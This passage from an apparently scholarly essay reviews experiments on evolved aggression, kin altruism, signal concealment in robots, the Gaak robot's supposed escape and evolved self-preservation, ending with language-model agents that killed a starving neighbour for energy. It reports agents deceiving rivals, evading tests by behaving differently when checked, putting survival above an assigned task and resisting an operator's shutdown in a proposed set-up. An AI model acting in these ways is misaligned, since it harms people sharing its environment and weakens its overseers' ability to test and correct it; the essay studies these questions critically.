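This result bears more directly than any other from these worlds on the claim that selection in general produces aggression. The agents competed for the same food under the same rules of inheritance, in a world that didn't score them, and aggression fell sharply when one number changed. It didn't fall to zero, and nobody has tried the opposite change, making attacks injure the attacker. The hawk–dove game predicts that this would affect aggression at least as much.

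A related experiment made agents more fragile by starting newborns with 1 health point instead of 5 and halving the speed at which agents healed. Agents attacked less often and moved a little more, even though their victims were easier to kill. Attackers also started life as fragile newborns, and Bejjani and colleagues suspect that young agents first had to concentrate on finding food.

The experiments varied the food supply only on the beach, where agents couldn't attack. So it isn't known whether plentiful food leads to more killing in a world this size, as it led to more raiding on the small grid. The agents also had inherited colours that others could see, which would in theory allow them to spare their own kind as ravens do, but the attack and kill rates don't show whether they did.

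### The attack button

A sceptic could say that these experiments assume what they set out to show. The designers included an attack action, without which the agents could not have been aggressive, and then announced that aggression had emerged when the agents used it.

Selection doesn't necessarily favour attack just because agents are able to attack. Turchin and Burtsev's first agents had an attack action but no connection that triggered it, and some of their descendants were doves. In the simulated ocean, agents had the same attack action in all three versions but used it much less when it did less damage. Predation is even harder to evolve in Avida. According to Fortuna and colleagues, its predators descend from prey, and an organism becomes a predator only if a mutation puts an attack instruction into its genome. It must then find and kill neighbours often enough to make up for the time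 it spends on them.

Leaving out the attack button wouldn't make an experiment more neutral, because the agents would then have no means of attack, like Bredeche and Montanier's robots. Agents can also find ways to exploit each other that aren't on any list of actions, as Tierra's parasites did by using an ordinary ability to run code.

The sceptic has a stronger case about the payoffs, which were chosen by people. A single action in the ocean kills everything in nine cells, all the victim's resources fall to the ground, and the attacker never gets hurt. Few animals can attack on such favourable terms. A lion can break its jaw attacking a buffalo, and it can't kill nine buffalo at once. With V large and C close to zero, the hawk–dove game already predicts that everyone will fight, so finding that agents kill each other under these rules adds rather little. The new information is how the killing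 changes with vision, weapons and health.

The other actions available to agents can bias the result too. The ocean agents could kill a neighbour but couldn't threaten it, trade with it or give it food, so killing was the only way to get its biomass. Zavertanyy and Makarenko likewise removed an option when they switched off cooperative defence. A fair test would include peaceful ways to benefit from a neighbour that take similar effort, and see which strategies spread. Attacks by language-model agents are even harder to interpret, because these agents have already picked up ideas about fighting from their training text.

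A simple control can test this objection. An experimenter can add a dummy action that does nothing but carries the same penalty as an attack, then count how often evolved agents use each. Mutation alone will keep the dummy in occasional use. If agents attack more often than they use the dummy, selection is favouring attack, and the difference measures how strongly. Without this control, the 1.5 per cent in the ocean is hard to interpret, because nobody knows how often those agents would have used a dummy action.

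## Kinship, group selection, sacrifice and deceit

In Turchin and Burtsev's world, agents that could recognise relatives made way for them and often attacked strangers. Relatives share genes, so an agent with a gene for helping relatives may be helping others that carry the same gene. How much agents help each other should therefore depend on how closely related the agents in a group are, even if food, bodies and available actions stay the same. Experimenters can test this with robots because they can choose whether to group clones or strangers together.

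### Hamilton's rule

In 1964 W. D. Hamilton, who later proposed the selfish herd, worked out when helping should spread. His condition is

rb > c

Here *c* is the number of offspring the helper loses by helping, and *b* is the number the recipient gains. Relatedness, *r*, is how much more alike the two are genetically than two individuals drawn at random from the population. It is 1 for clones, 0.5 for full siblings, 0.125 for cousins and 0 for strangers.

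Suppose helping leaves the helper with one fewer offspring and the recipient with four more (*c* = 1, *b* = 4). Between full siblings, the helping gene gains 0.5 × 4 = 2 copies through the recipient and loses 1 through the helper, so it spreads. Between cousins, it gains only half a copy and still loses 1, so it declines. The gain equals the loss at a relatedness of *r* = 0.25, and helping spreads when relatedness is higher than that.

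Biologists still argue about how much the rule explains. According to *The inclusive fitness controversy*, its most general form covers every case of natural selection, even between non-relatives, and treats *r*, *b* and *c* as statistics that describe the population. Because that form fits every case, no result could contradict it. To test the rule, researchers have to fix the three numbers beforehand and then see what evolves. This is nearly impossible with animals, because nobody can measure exactly how many offspring an animal loses by helping another.

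### Robots that gave food away

Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, set the cost and benefit of sharing in advance. They simulated groups of eight small Alice robots, which had 60 seconds to push food items to a white wall. When a robot delivered an item, one output of its neural network determined whether it kept the reward, worth *c* points, or got nothing while the other seven split *b* points between them. A robot's chance of becoming a parent was proportional to the points it received, so sharing never directly improved the sharer's own chance.

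The team set relatedness by mixing clones. In a group with seven copies of one genome and one of another, the average relatedness is 0.75. Splits of 6:1:1 and 3:3:2 give about 0.54 and 0.25, and the team also used groups of eight clones and groups of eight unrelated individuals. They combined these five levels with five ratios of cost to benefit and evolved 20 populations for each combination, making 500 populations in total, each over 500 generations.

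The first robots had random genomes and shared about half of their food. By the end, robots shared nearly everything where *r* was greater than *c*/*b*, and almost nothing where it was smaller. In the four combinations where the two were equal, average sharing stayed at about half, but the levels in individual populations drifted far apart, as expected if sharing makes no difference to a genome's success. These break-even cases are the most convincing part of the result because relatedness rose in steps of about a quarter, and without them the switch could have come anywhere within a step.

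At the lowest ratio, 0.01, an item was worth about a hundred times as much to the rest of the group as to the robot that delivered it. Unrelated robots still kept almost all of it, while robots with a relatedness of only 0.25 gave nearly all of it away.

Hamilton's original rule assumes that mutations have small effects, but in over 40 per cent of the cases that Waibel and colleagues tested, a single moderate mutation changed a robot's foraging performance by more than a quarter. The rule still predicted the switch. The experiment did keep another of the rule's assumptions, that payoffs add up, so a shared item was worth the same whether or not anyone else shared. In nature the value of help often depends on what others are doing, and the experiment doesn't show that the simple rule works in such cases. The robots also had sharing as a ready-made option, much as the agents in the simulated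 ocean had attack.

### Signals near food and poison

A robot can either share or not share, but a signal can help other robots, mislead them or mean nothing. A signal also has no effect until other robots evolve a response to it.

In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) simulated groups of ten robots in an arena three metres square, with food near one corner and poison near the opposite one. Both gave off the same red light. A robot could tell them apart only after driving onto the paper underneath, which was grey for food and black for poison. Every twentieth of a second, a robot gained a point if it was at the food and lost a point if it was at the poison. It could also switch on a ring of blue light, which used no energy and was visible to the other robots.

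A robot that lights up at the food helps others find it. But only eight of the ten robots fit around the food, and they sometimes push each other away, so lighting up can leave a robot with fewer points.

The team varied how related the robots in a group were and how parents were selected. Each group consisted of either ten clones or ten unrelated robots. The parents of the next generation were either the best 200 of the 1,000 robots or all the robots from the best 20 of the 100 groups, so a fifth of the robots became parents in every treatment. The robots, the arena and the points stayed the same. Each treatment had 20 runs of 500 generations, plus controls with the blue lights disabled.

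An invented example shows why this should matter. Suppose the sender loses 10 points by lighting up at the food, and each of the other nine robots gains 5. Among unrelated robots scored individually, the sender falls behind the neighbours it helped. In a group of clones, the same genome loses 10 points and gains 45, for a net gain of 35. Scoring whole groups works similarly, because the sender's group rises in the ranking and the experimenters copy all its members together.

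| Group members | Parents | What evolved | Foraging, compared with disabled lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | Best groups | Honest signals: at food in 12 runs, at poison in 8 | Better |
| Clones | Best individuals | Honest signals at food or poison | Better |
| Unrelated | Best groups | Honest signals at food or poison | Better |
| Unrelated | Best individuals | Misleading light, mostly away from food | 4.7% worse |

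*The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies* (Mitri, 2009), a doctoral thesis on these experiments, reports that the three improvements ranged from 7.1 to 16.7 per cent. Either kinship or group scoring was enough for honest signals to evolve.

Signalling at the food worked better than signalling at the poison. Among clones selected by group, populations that marked the food scored 259.6 on average, and those that marked the poison scored 197.0. Robots at the food can keep their lights on while they feed, and their blue light remains visible when the crowd hides the food's red light. Yet none of the eight poison-marking populations switched to marking the food in the last 200 generations. If a robot starts to light up at the food while the others still flee from blue light, it drives them away from the food, so each small step towards marking the food lowers the score.

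In the other two treatments where honest signals evolved, robots that detected poison lit up only about a fifth of the time, compared with 82.3 per cent among clones selected by group. Four populations in these two treatments switched to marking food, presumably because they lost less by giving up a weaker poison code.

When unrelated robots competed as individuals, they tended to light up far from the food in all 20 runs, yet in 17 of those runs they were attracted to blue light. Floreano and colleagues suggested that the attraction had evolved early, when robots still flashed at random and the light was brightest where they gathered to feed. Lighting up elsewhere would then have evolved to draw rivals away. Floreano and colleagues called this strategy deceptive, but a closer look at the same kind of population later led researchers to describe it differently.

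### From accidental cue to concealment

In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) followed this last treatment generation by generation. They again evolved 100 groups of ten unrelated robots and copied the 200 best individuals. The genome was now 264 bits long, with eight bits for each of the 33 connection weights.

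To measure how much the blue light revealed about the food's location, they ranked the four quarters of a robot's view by brightness and recorded which one contained the food. Their index is 0 if the food is equally likely to be in any quarter and 1 if it is always in the quarter with the same brightness rank. For example, if the food were in the brightest quarter 52 per cent of the time and in each of the others 16 per cent, the index would be 0.12.

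In a first experiment, the team made the robots flash at random half of the time, wherever they were, so no robot could use its light to send a message. But robots that had found food stayed there, and their combined flashes meant that from the third generation on, there was more blue light near the food than elsewhere. After the ninth generation, the robots were attracted to blue light.

The researchers then let the flashing evolve too:

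1. For the first three generations, the robots flashed about half of the time everywhere.
2. As they became better at finding food and staying there, the light began to reveal where it was. The index peaked at 0.12 in generation 16.
3. Robots that followed the light crowded around the food. A robot that lit up there attracted competitors and lost points, so genomes that kept the light off near food left more copies.
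4. After generation 52, robots lit up less often near the food than near the poison or elsewhere. By then the light had lost much of its information.
5. Robots then became less attracted to the light, mostly between generations 36 and 200. Lighting up at the food now brought fewer competitors and cost less, so selection against it weakened as well.

The robots never stopped signalling altogether because the better they hid the food, the less any one of them lost by revealing its location. Eventually, selection was too weak to remove the mutations that kept switching their lights back on. In the last ten generations, 61.5 per cent of the robots never lit up near food, but 11.2 per cent did so more than half of the time.

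Mitri and colleagues tested the role of mutation by cutting mutation and recombination rates to a hundredth of their original values halfway through the run. The robots then lit up near food 8 per cent of the time, down from 12. Their light still revealed just as much about where the food was, because with fewer damaging mutations more robots found the food, and their greater number made up for each one lighting up less often.

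Evolved signalling can fall anywhere between concealment and honesty. In *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2010) selected robots individually at five levels of relatedness, with 30 populations at each. The more closely related the robots were, the more reliably their light pointed to food and the more points they earned. A control population that couldn't see blue light showed no link between relatedness and points, so the benefit must have come through the signals.

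How often the robots signalled was a poor guide to whether they were honest or cooperating. Overall, closely related robots didn't signal significantly more than unrelated ones. Populations that signalled more scored higher if the robots were clones and lower if they were unrelated.

Bacteria that coordinate through chemical signals show a similar pattern. In the selection experiment reported in *Conflict of interest and signal interference*, their signalling partly broke down when relatedness was low.

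### Did the robots lie?

The press reported the 2009 experiment as a story about dishonest machines. Yong (2009), in *Robots evolve to deceive one another*, describes the procedure accurately, but writes that the robots evolved to conceal information "and deceive one another", as if concealment and deception were the same. Discover called the robots "greedy deception-bots".

Lying normally involves intending to make somebody believe something false. These robots had 11 inputs wired directly to three outputs, and no part of the network represented what another robot believed. A strong negative weight between the food sensor and the light is enough to keep the light off at the food, and such weights spread because robots that had them scored more points. Language-model agents that mislead rival bidders are a different case, since they can at least put a plan into words. *After 150 years of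 watching*, a paper on comparing animal minds, reasonably concludes from the 2007 robots that behaviour that works as deception can arise in very simple systems, so deception alone is no sign of an advanced mind. The complexity of the deception and the range of situations in which it works would be better evidence.

The robots mostly didn't send false signals either. Mitri defines a deceptive signal, roughly, as one that leaves the robots that see it worse off than if they had seen nothing. A robot would be deceiving the others if it lit up in an empty corner to lure them there. Her thesis concludes that the robots "did not evolve to deceive each other" but concealed information by suppressing the light. When a robot goes dark at the food, the others have to search for themselves.

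The data fit her conclusion fairly well. Flashing became rarer overall, with the largest drop near the food. If robots had benefited from luring rivals away, flashing far from the food should have become more common. The robots also stayed slightly attracted to blue light for all 500 generations, which suggests that following it still helped the follower on average.

The 4.7 per cent loss in the 2007 experiment is harder to explain, because concealment alone should leave robots no worse off than robots without lights. In the 2010 experiment, unrelated robots that could see blue light also scored lower than those that couldn't. Perhaps the few remaining flashes still misled some robots or worsened the crowding at the food. The light apparently did some harm overall, but there is little sign that selection favoured it as a lure.

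About a third of the robots came to avoid blue light, and more than a third were strongly attracted to it. Discover reported instead that a few robots avoided it "on the principle" that a flashing robot must be far from food. Mitri and colleagues attribute the variety of responses to weak selection, since almost any response can persist when a signal carries little information.

Concealment is not aggression either, since a dark robot takes nothing from the others. It is selfish only in that the robot doesn't give away information when doing so would harm it. Ofria's organisms came closer to deceit, because they replicated slowly only where a test would have detected faster replication. In both cases the behaviour evolved because showing a trait was a disadvantage. Among the robots, that disadvantage disappeared when they were clones or when the experimenters scored them as a group.

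### Clones and teams as a design method

These experiments suggest that engineers can get cooperative robots by giving all members of a team the same genome and scoring the team as a whole. *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* states the general principle that a swarm meets its designer's objective better when each robot's interest is closer to the group's welfare.

Kinship also favoured helping in other robots. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, robots evolved in pairs, with ten runs for each condition. Robots paired with clones evolved to help their partners often. Those paired with strangers actively avoided helping, since they helped even less than they did by accident when they couldn't see their partner.

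Scoring teams of unrelated robots is a weaker method. In the 2007 experiment, it produced the worst foragers of the four treatments when the lights were disabled. This is probably because poor performers in a good team pass on their genomes along with the rest, so selection removes them slowly. Teams of clones avoid this problem because every member has the same genome.

Even clones can fail to cooperate if cooperation takes skill. *To Cooperate or Not to Cooperate* used a version of the stag hunt, a game in which an individual can catch a hare alone but needs a partner to catch a stag. The researchers started with populations that hunted only hares and paired every individual with its own clone. Only 4 of 30 runs evolved the cooperative strategy. When the first genomes were random, stags made up more than half of the catch in 12 of 30 runs. Cloning removes the conflict of interest between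 partners, but mutation still has to produce two hunters that can coordinate, and selection does little to favor the clumsy intermediate stages in a population that is already good at catching hares. The eight populations that kept marking poison were similarly stuck, signaling honestly but with the worse code.

The recipe is also unnecessary when helping benefits the helper. Floreano and Keller call help that benefits both sides cooperation, and help that lowers the helper's own fitness altruism. When their robots had only large tokens, which took two robots to push, cooperative pushing evolved in all 20 runs. When small tokens were also available, only clones pushed mostly large ones. In the simulated world of *On The Evolutionary Origin of Symbolic Communication*, agents reproduced when two of them came close together, and signalling evolved without a fitness function or enforced selection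 between groups. Both partners could gain from meeting, so neither needed to make a sacrifice.

A more serious limitation is that all this cooperation took place inside groups that never met. The clones were honest with each other, but no group could rob or mislead another. Scoring whole teams removes the reason to compete with teammates, but the teams still compete with each other. Turchin and Burtsev's starlings, for instance, cooperated in attacking intruders. An experimenter could test whether teams of clones are harmless to outsiders by putting two teams in the same arena, with room for only one at the food.

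## Whether evolved robots become independent

People who expect selection to make machines independent often tell the story of a robot called Gaak. In 2002 the roboticist Noel Sharkey ran a show called "Living Robots" at Magna, a science centre in Rotherham, northern England. Prey robots fed from light, predators drained energy from the prey, and people picked the parents of the next generation. When the show opened, the NZ Herald reported that the robots might eventually hunt in packs or form herds.

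On 19 June, about three months into the show, the predator robot Gaak was outside the arena in a small makeshift paddock. *Robot learns how to escape from exhibition* (Higgens, 2002) reports that Sharkey turned his back on the robot, returned 15 minutes later and found that it had forced its way out. It had gone down an access slope and through the front door, and a visitor nearly drove over it at the entrance to the car park. Sharkey said its ability to get out of the building had "surprised us all", but that the robots were harmless.

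### Did Gaak escape?

Gaak could only have escaped on purpose if something in its controller represented being outside, or at least steered it towards the exit because it was an exit. Nobody has published evidence of either, and simpler explanations account for the known facts.

A predator robot has to drive around to find prey, and if it finds none, as in an empty paddock, it will probably keep driving. Even at 10 centimetres per second, it would cover 90 metres in 15 minutes. Obstacle avoidance could have done most of the steering, because a robot that turns away from walls follows a barrier until it reaches a gap or doorway, then drives through.

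Accounts differ on how Gaak left the paddock. Higgens says it forced its way out, which would take only a motor and a flimsy fence. In OxPol's later retelling, *Escape of the Gaak*, it travels along a barrier, finds a gap and crosses the car park to the M1 motorway. Sharkey wasn't watching, so both versions are presumably reconstructions. OxPol concludes that learning machines are unpredictable, which may be true, but an unpredictable movement needn't have a purpose. Magna lost another robot, a 13-foot balloon with a computer for avoiding obstacles, while two technicians were moving it. The news story reposted as *The robots are loose!... Well, one, anyway* also called this an escape, but blamed a freak gust of wind.

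Robots in evolution experiments can leave their arenas simply because of where their sensors are. *Innate Motivation for Robot Swarms by Minimizing Surprise* (2024) describes evolving controllers on small wheeled robots with ground sensors at the front. A robot driving backwards detected the edge of the arena only when it was almost completely outside, so the team added walls further out.

No reported selection rule at Magna rewarded leaving. Predators got their energy from prey, and there were none in the car park, so a predator that left for good would have run out of energy. At most, leaving was correlated with a trait that was selected for. Selection for persistent driving, for instance, would also produce robots that get out of any enclosure with a hole.

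The event also had no control. Sharkey could have put Gaak back in the paddock 20 times, moved the opening between trials, and done the same with a robot that had a random genome. If Gaak had got out much more often than the other robot, and had headed for the opening wherever it was, wandering would be a poor explanation. The only evidence is one exit by one of 12 robots, and newspapers don't report robots that stay in the paddock. Ordinary movement, obstacle avoidance and luck are enough to explain what happened, though nobody can now rule out a more interesting explanation.

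Sharkey's later remarks don't support the idea that a robot wanted to be free. In an interview for cs4fn's *Robot Wars*, which doesn't mention Gaak, he said there was "not one shred of evidence" that any machine had ever felt or seen anything. He also said that research at a museum has to be entertaining and dramatic. When he warned against military robots in Times Higher Education's *Danger, danger* (2009), he objected that robots can't discriminate well enough to be trusted with killing, not that they might have plans of their own.

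Gaak certainly acted without instructions, as does nearly every robot with an evolved controller. In embodied evolution, as Bredeche and colleagues describe it, each robot even replaces its own genome without waiting for the others. Selection can change what a robot does when left alone, but the designers chose to give it that freedom. They also wrote the rules for exchanging genomes, and the early experiments had modest aims, such as getting eight robots to drive towards a light.

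### Robots that live on batteries

A robot's ability to keep itself supplied with energy is easier to study, because researchers can measure it and make survival depend on it. Kenji Doya and Eiji Uchibe did this in their Cyber Rodent project, which they described in 2005. A Cyber Rodent is a two-wheeled robot 22 centimetres long, with a camera and a magnetic jaw that latches onto battery packs. Doya explains that it can't build another robot, so it reproduces only in software, by copying its "genes" to other robots over an infrared link.

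In an early experiment, the robots learned to catch battery packs by reinforcement learning, and their genes set how fast they learned and how much they explored at random. The researchers bred from the simulated robots that caught the most packs, and the settings that evolved also helped the physical robots learn. Because the researchers selected explicitly for collecting energy, we learn little from the fact that the robots collected it. MIT Technology Review's *I Rodent* describes one Cyber Rodent that just sat there instead of collecting packs, and Doya called it lazy.

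In *Darwinian embodied evolution of the learning ability for survival*, Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2007) dropped the central score. Individuals reproduced only by exchanging genomes with another robot, and their chance of having offspring depended on how much energy they had at that moment. Because the team had few robots, each one hosted a population of virtual individuals that took turns controlling it. The researchers tested the resulting controllers on two physical robots.

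The most detailed results come from Elfwing and Doya (2014), in *Emergence of Polymorphic Mating Strategies in Robot Colonies*. They simulated four Cyber Rodents in an arena 2.5 metres square with between 4 and 16 batteries. An individual lived for at most 1,200 time steps (288 seconds) and died early if its energy ran out. They ran ten populations for 1,000 generations at each of seven battery densities.

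Almost all the robots in the last generations went for a battery if that was all they could see, and mated if they could see only another robot's face. They differed when they saw both a battery and the back of another robot. "Foragers" went for the battery. "Trackers" with enough energy followed the other robot and waited for it to turn around, since mating required the two to face each other. Of the 70 populations, 33 consisted mainly of foragers, 28 mainly of trackers, and 9 were mixed. The number of batteries had no detectable effect on which type evolved.

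In the mixed population that Elfwing and Doya studied most closely, foragers spent 77.5 per cent of their lives foraging and hardly any time waiting, while trackers spent 57.6 per cent foraging and 21.5 per cent waiting. When the researchers fixed the proportions of the two types, robots averaged about 16 offspring each in an all-forager population and about 20 in an all-tracker population. Foragers still persisted because a forager surrounded by trackers did very well. It kept collecting batteries while the trackers lined themselves up with it. The mix was stable when about a quarter of the robots were foragers, much as hawks and doves settle at a fixed ratio in the hawk-dove game.

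Elfwing and Doya describe the foragers as cheaters, or parasites, that rely on others to arrange meetings. So the robots that put their own energy first depended most on their neighbours. The trackers gave up a little energy to mate more often. Selection favoured energy only as far as it led to offspring.

The experimenters also supplied much of this independence. Each captured battery reappeared elsewhere in the arena. The robots had ready-made modules for foraging and mating, and a fixed reward of 1 for catching a battery or mating successfully. Five of the 51 genes controlled the choice between the modules. Another 42 adjusted extra rewards that speed up learning but, in theory, don't change which behaviour is best. Even with this help, a few robots in the last generations caught no batteries, usually because they got trapped in a corner and never learned to get out.

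Despite these limits, self-supply is the only kind of independence that researchers have evolved repeatedly. It appeared in Floreano and Keller's robots that returned to their charger, in Bredeche and Montanier's foragers and in the Cyber Rodents, under both explicit and implicit selection. In each case, running out of energy reduced a robot's chances of leaving descendants, and the robot had a way to get more energy. None of these experiments rewarded independence from people, and the robots still relied on people to keep the arenas stocked with energy.

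### How evolution could build in a drive to survive

A robot can keep its battery charged by reflex, without having survival as a goal. Self-preservation is more worrying if it is a goal and the robot can learn new ways to achieve it. In 1991, David Ackley and Michael Littman built the standard model of how this could happen by combining evolution with learning in a simulated world of plants, carnivores, walls and trees.

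Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, describe how the agents work. Each has two small neural networks. The action network chooses where to move. Its starting weights are inherited, but they change as the agent learns. The evaluation network rates the agent's current situation with a single number, and its weights are inherited and never change during life. The agent learns from the difference between two successive ratings:

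reward = rating now − rating one step earlier

Suppose an agent steps towards a plant and its rating rises from 0.4 to 0.6. The reward is 0.2, so the agent becomes more likely to make that move in similar situations. If the rating had fallen, the move would have become less likely. If another agent had inherited an evaluation network that gives high ratings near carnivores, it would learn to approach them through the same rule, and it would probably die before it had many offspring.

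Evolution therefore determines what an agent finds rewarding, and the agent learns how to get it. Over many generations, the surviving evaluation networks should be those that rate highly the situations in which their ancestors survived and reproduced. In the version that Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo rebuilt, the inputs to both networks include the agent's own health and energy, so a genome could make a full store of energy rewarding in itself. Unlike an agent with only an inherited reflex, an agent with such a genome could learn ways of protecting its energy supply that none of its ancestors had used.

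This could plausibly produce a drive for self-preservation, but an indirect one. An agent can inherit a preference for things that went along with staying alive, such as food, shelter and distance from carnivores. Whether it would also resist a new threat, such as a person trying to switch it off, would depend on whether that threat affected anything the evaluation network could detect.

Ackley and Littman reported that populations with both evolution and learning outlived the others. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo point out that the original paper gave few settings and no statistical tests, so they ran each version 4,000 times. They recorded how long each world's agents took to die out, stopping after 2,000 steps. They also tried replacing the neural networks with short lists of weighted if-then rules.

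| What could change | Neural networks | Rule lists |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | 1,075 steps | 1,277 steps |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 1,149 |
| Evolution only | 837 | 1,013 |
| Neither (fixed weights) | 905 | Not tested |

Agents that moved at random lasted 864 steps on average, slightly longer than agents with neural networks that evolved but did not learn. Adding evolution to learning gained the network agents about 60 steps, whereas switching from networks to rules gained about 200. Combining evolution and learning worked best in both columns, which supports Ackley and Littman's main finding, but evolving helped only modestly. Good goals may also need more than 2,000 steps to evolve.

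More importantly, these figures measure how long populations lasted, not what the agents found rewarding. A population can last longer because its members value their own energy, or because they happened to pick up a useful habit of moving along walls. To tell which, researchers would have to examine the evolved evaluation networks, or put the agents in a new situation and see what they learn to protect.

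Kanagawa and Doya's simulation, in which some prey evolved fear of predators, comes closer because it recorded the inherited rewards directly. Under the default conditions, eating became clearly rewarding for both predators and prey. Movement became rewarding for the prey in every run, but for the predators in only some. Even the reward for eating wasn't universal, since the wide-mouthed predators were an exception.

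The agents could sense their own energy, but their reward formula had no term for energy or for staying alive, so a general drive to go on existing could not evolve, although hunger and fear could. This is evidence that selection can produce some of the ingredients of self-preservation in special set-ups where the rewards themselves are inherited. We don't know whether these ingredients would combine into something broader.

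Some researchers would like to build such drives on purpose. In *Toward evolutionary and developmental intelligence*, Doya and Taniguchi (2019) propose that artificial agents should first acquire the ability to survive and reproduce, and only then be given tasks, through additional social rewards like those used to train animals. For software, they take survival to mean that people keep using it. They suggest that this order might spare programmers from spelling out common sense, such as not destroying oneself or doing things that others hate.

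The first half of that claim is reasonable, since an agent that values its survival has a reason not to destroy itself. The second half is doubtful. Turchin and Burtsev's hawks survived by robbing their neighbours, which the neighbours would presumably have hated. The second half would hold only if harming others made an agent less likely to survive or be copied. That might be true under Doya and Taniguchi's definition of survival, because people could stop using a harmful program, but then the restraint would come from the users' choices and not from the drive to survive.

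### Survival before the task

An agent with a drive to survive may still do its job, so testing for the third kind of independence requires a conflict between the two. The researcher has to give the agent a task that lowers its chance of surviving and see whether it abandons the task or accepts the risk. A separate argument, that a capable system would protect itself as a means to almost any goal, doesn't depend on evolved drives.

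Researchers have seldom set up such a conflict in evolved robots. Haasdijk and colleagues gave their robots both a task and a survival requirement, but the two hardly clashed. The Cyber Rodents had to divide their time between batteries and mating, a real conflict, but both activities led to offspring and neither was work for someone else. Most of the robots also had a fixed maximum lifespan. A robot that the program will replace after 1,200 steps regardless of its behavior gains nothing from a tendency to resist replacement, and it usually has no action that would let it try.

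*Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence* (2021) redefined several video games so that survival counted instead of points. In Space Invaders, the evolved player hid from the last remaining alien and so survived longer. In one version of Boxing, the player stayed in a corner and punched constantly to keep its opponent away. In another, it fought more aggressively, but avoided scoring too many points and ran down the clock.

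The first player did exactly what selection favoured. Somebody who wanted the aliens shot would call it disobedient, but it wasn't rewarded for shooting them. The researchers report only the first solution they obtained for each game, so it isn't clear how often hiding or fighting would evolve. These players show that survival can replace the ordinary aim of a game when the experimenter removes the reward for that aim, but they aren't evidence that a player rewarded for shooting aliens would evolve to hide from them.

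A fairer experiment would breed robots for carrying pucks and let an operator switch some of them off early. Suppose a robot leaves one descendant for every 100 steps it stays on. A robot that runs for its full 400 steps leaves four descendants, and one that lets the operator switch it off halfway through leaves two. Mutations that make robots avoid the operator should then spread, if the robots can detect the operator and get away. But if the breeder makes three extra copies of every robot that lets itself be switched off, those robots leave five descendants and the ones that flee still leave four, so selection favours compliance.

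Nobody appears to have run this experiment, and there is no good evidence that evolved robots preserve themselves at the expense of an assigned task. An operator could easily notice robots hiding in a small arena, but would find it harder to detect robots that, like Ofria's organisms, had evolved to comply only under test conditions.

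## Scarcity and aggression in learned and pretrained agents

In evolution experiments, competition changes a population because some genomes leave more copies than others. Competition can also change a single agent during its life, if the agent learns that attacking a rival brings more reward. Agents built on large language models usually change in neither way, because their weights stay fixed during the experiment. What they do when food runs short depends on their earlier training and on the text that describes the situation. Both learning agents and language-model agents have attacked rivals over scarce food in grid worlds much like Turchin and Burtsev's, but these attacks are not further cases of survival of the fittest.

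### Learning to remove a rival

The standard example of learned aggression is a game called Gathering. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) let two agents collect apples worth 1 point each, which grew back after a set time. An agent could also fire a beam straight ahead, and two hits removed a rival from the game for a while. Hits earned no points, so their only use was to leave all the apples to one agent.

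Each agent had a small neural network that estimated how many points each of its eight actions would eventually bring. The agent acted at random at first and corrected its estimates from experience over 40 million steps. Nobody copied the better agent or removed the worse one.

An invented example shows when the beam is worth using. Suppose an agent can pick one apple every five steps, and one apple grows back every five steps. Two agents sharing the apples equally get five each in 50 steps. An agent that removes its rival for those 50 steps gets ten, or nine if it misses one while aiming, which is still four more than it gets by sharing. If apples grow back twice as fast, both agents can already pick as fast as they are able, so removing the rival gains nothing.

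The trained agents behaved much like this, using the beam more often when apples grew back slowly or when a hit removed the rival for longer.

Zavertanyy and Makarenko's agents, by contrast, fought more when food was plentiful, probably because a well-fed victim had more energy to take. In Gathering, an attacker gains only its rival's share of the apples, which matters most when apples are scarce. So whether scarcity encourages attack depends on what the attacker gains.

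Leibo and colleagues also found that agents with larger neural networks used the beam more. But in a second game, Wolfpack, agents with larger networks cooperated more. Two wolves chased a prey and earned more if both were close by when one of them caught it, and those with larger networks hunted together more. The extra capacity probably helped agents learn the harder behaviour in each game, which was aiming at a moving rival rather than picking apples in the first, and hunting together rather than alone in Wolfpack.

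### Two starving language models

Language-model agents can read in the prompt what an attack is for, so they don't need millions of steps to discover it. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed such agents on a 30-by-30 grid. Moving used 2 units of energy, staying put used 1 and reproducing used 150, while a food source provided 50. Agents could send messages, share energy, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The researchers told the agents in the prompt that they would die if they ran out of energy, but gave them no goal, not even survival.

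In the most extreme test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units each and no food anywhere. If they stood still, they would last about 20 steps. An agent that killed the other could last roughly twice as long, but it would still die because no food ever arrived. The agents had no way of knowing that none would.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, attacked in 83.3 per cent of trials. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked in 50 per cent, and the other five models, including both of Anthropic's Claude models, never attacked. One agent warned its victim: "I am forced to attack due to my low energy. No hard feelings." When Masumori and Ikegami added one sentence telling the agents that they were players in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7 per cent.

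These percentages come from very few trials. Masumori and Ikegami don't state how many they ran, but every rate is a multiple of one sixth, and the standard deviations they report for sharing fit exactly six trials per model and prompt. The table converts the percentages to counts assuming six trials. Its last column comes from a separate test with poison.

| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was a game | Shared energy | Obeyed despite poison |
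|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials, so its true attack rate could be anywhere from about 36 per cent to nearly 100. A model that never attacked in six trials could still have a true rate of up to 46 per cent. The drop from 83.3 to 16.7 per cent is a change from five attacks to one, and a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 8 per cent of the time if the extra sentence had no effect.

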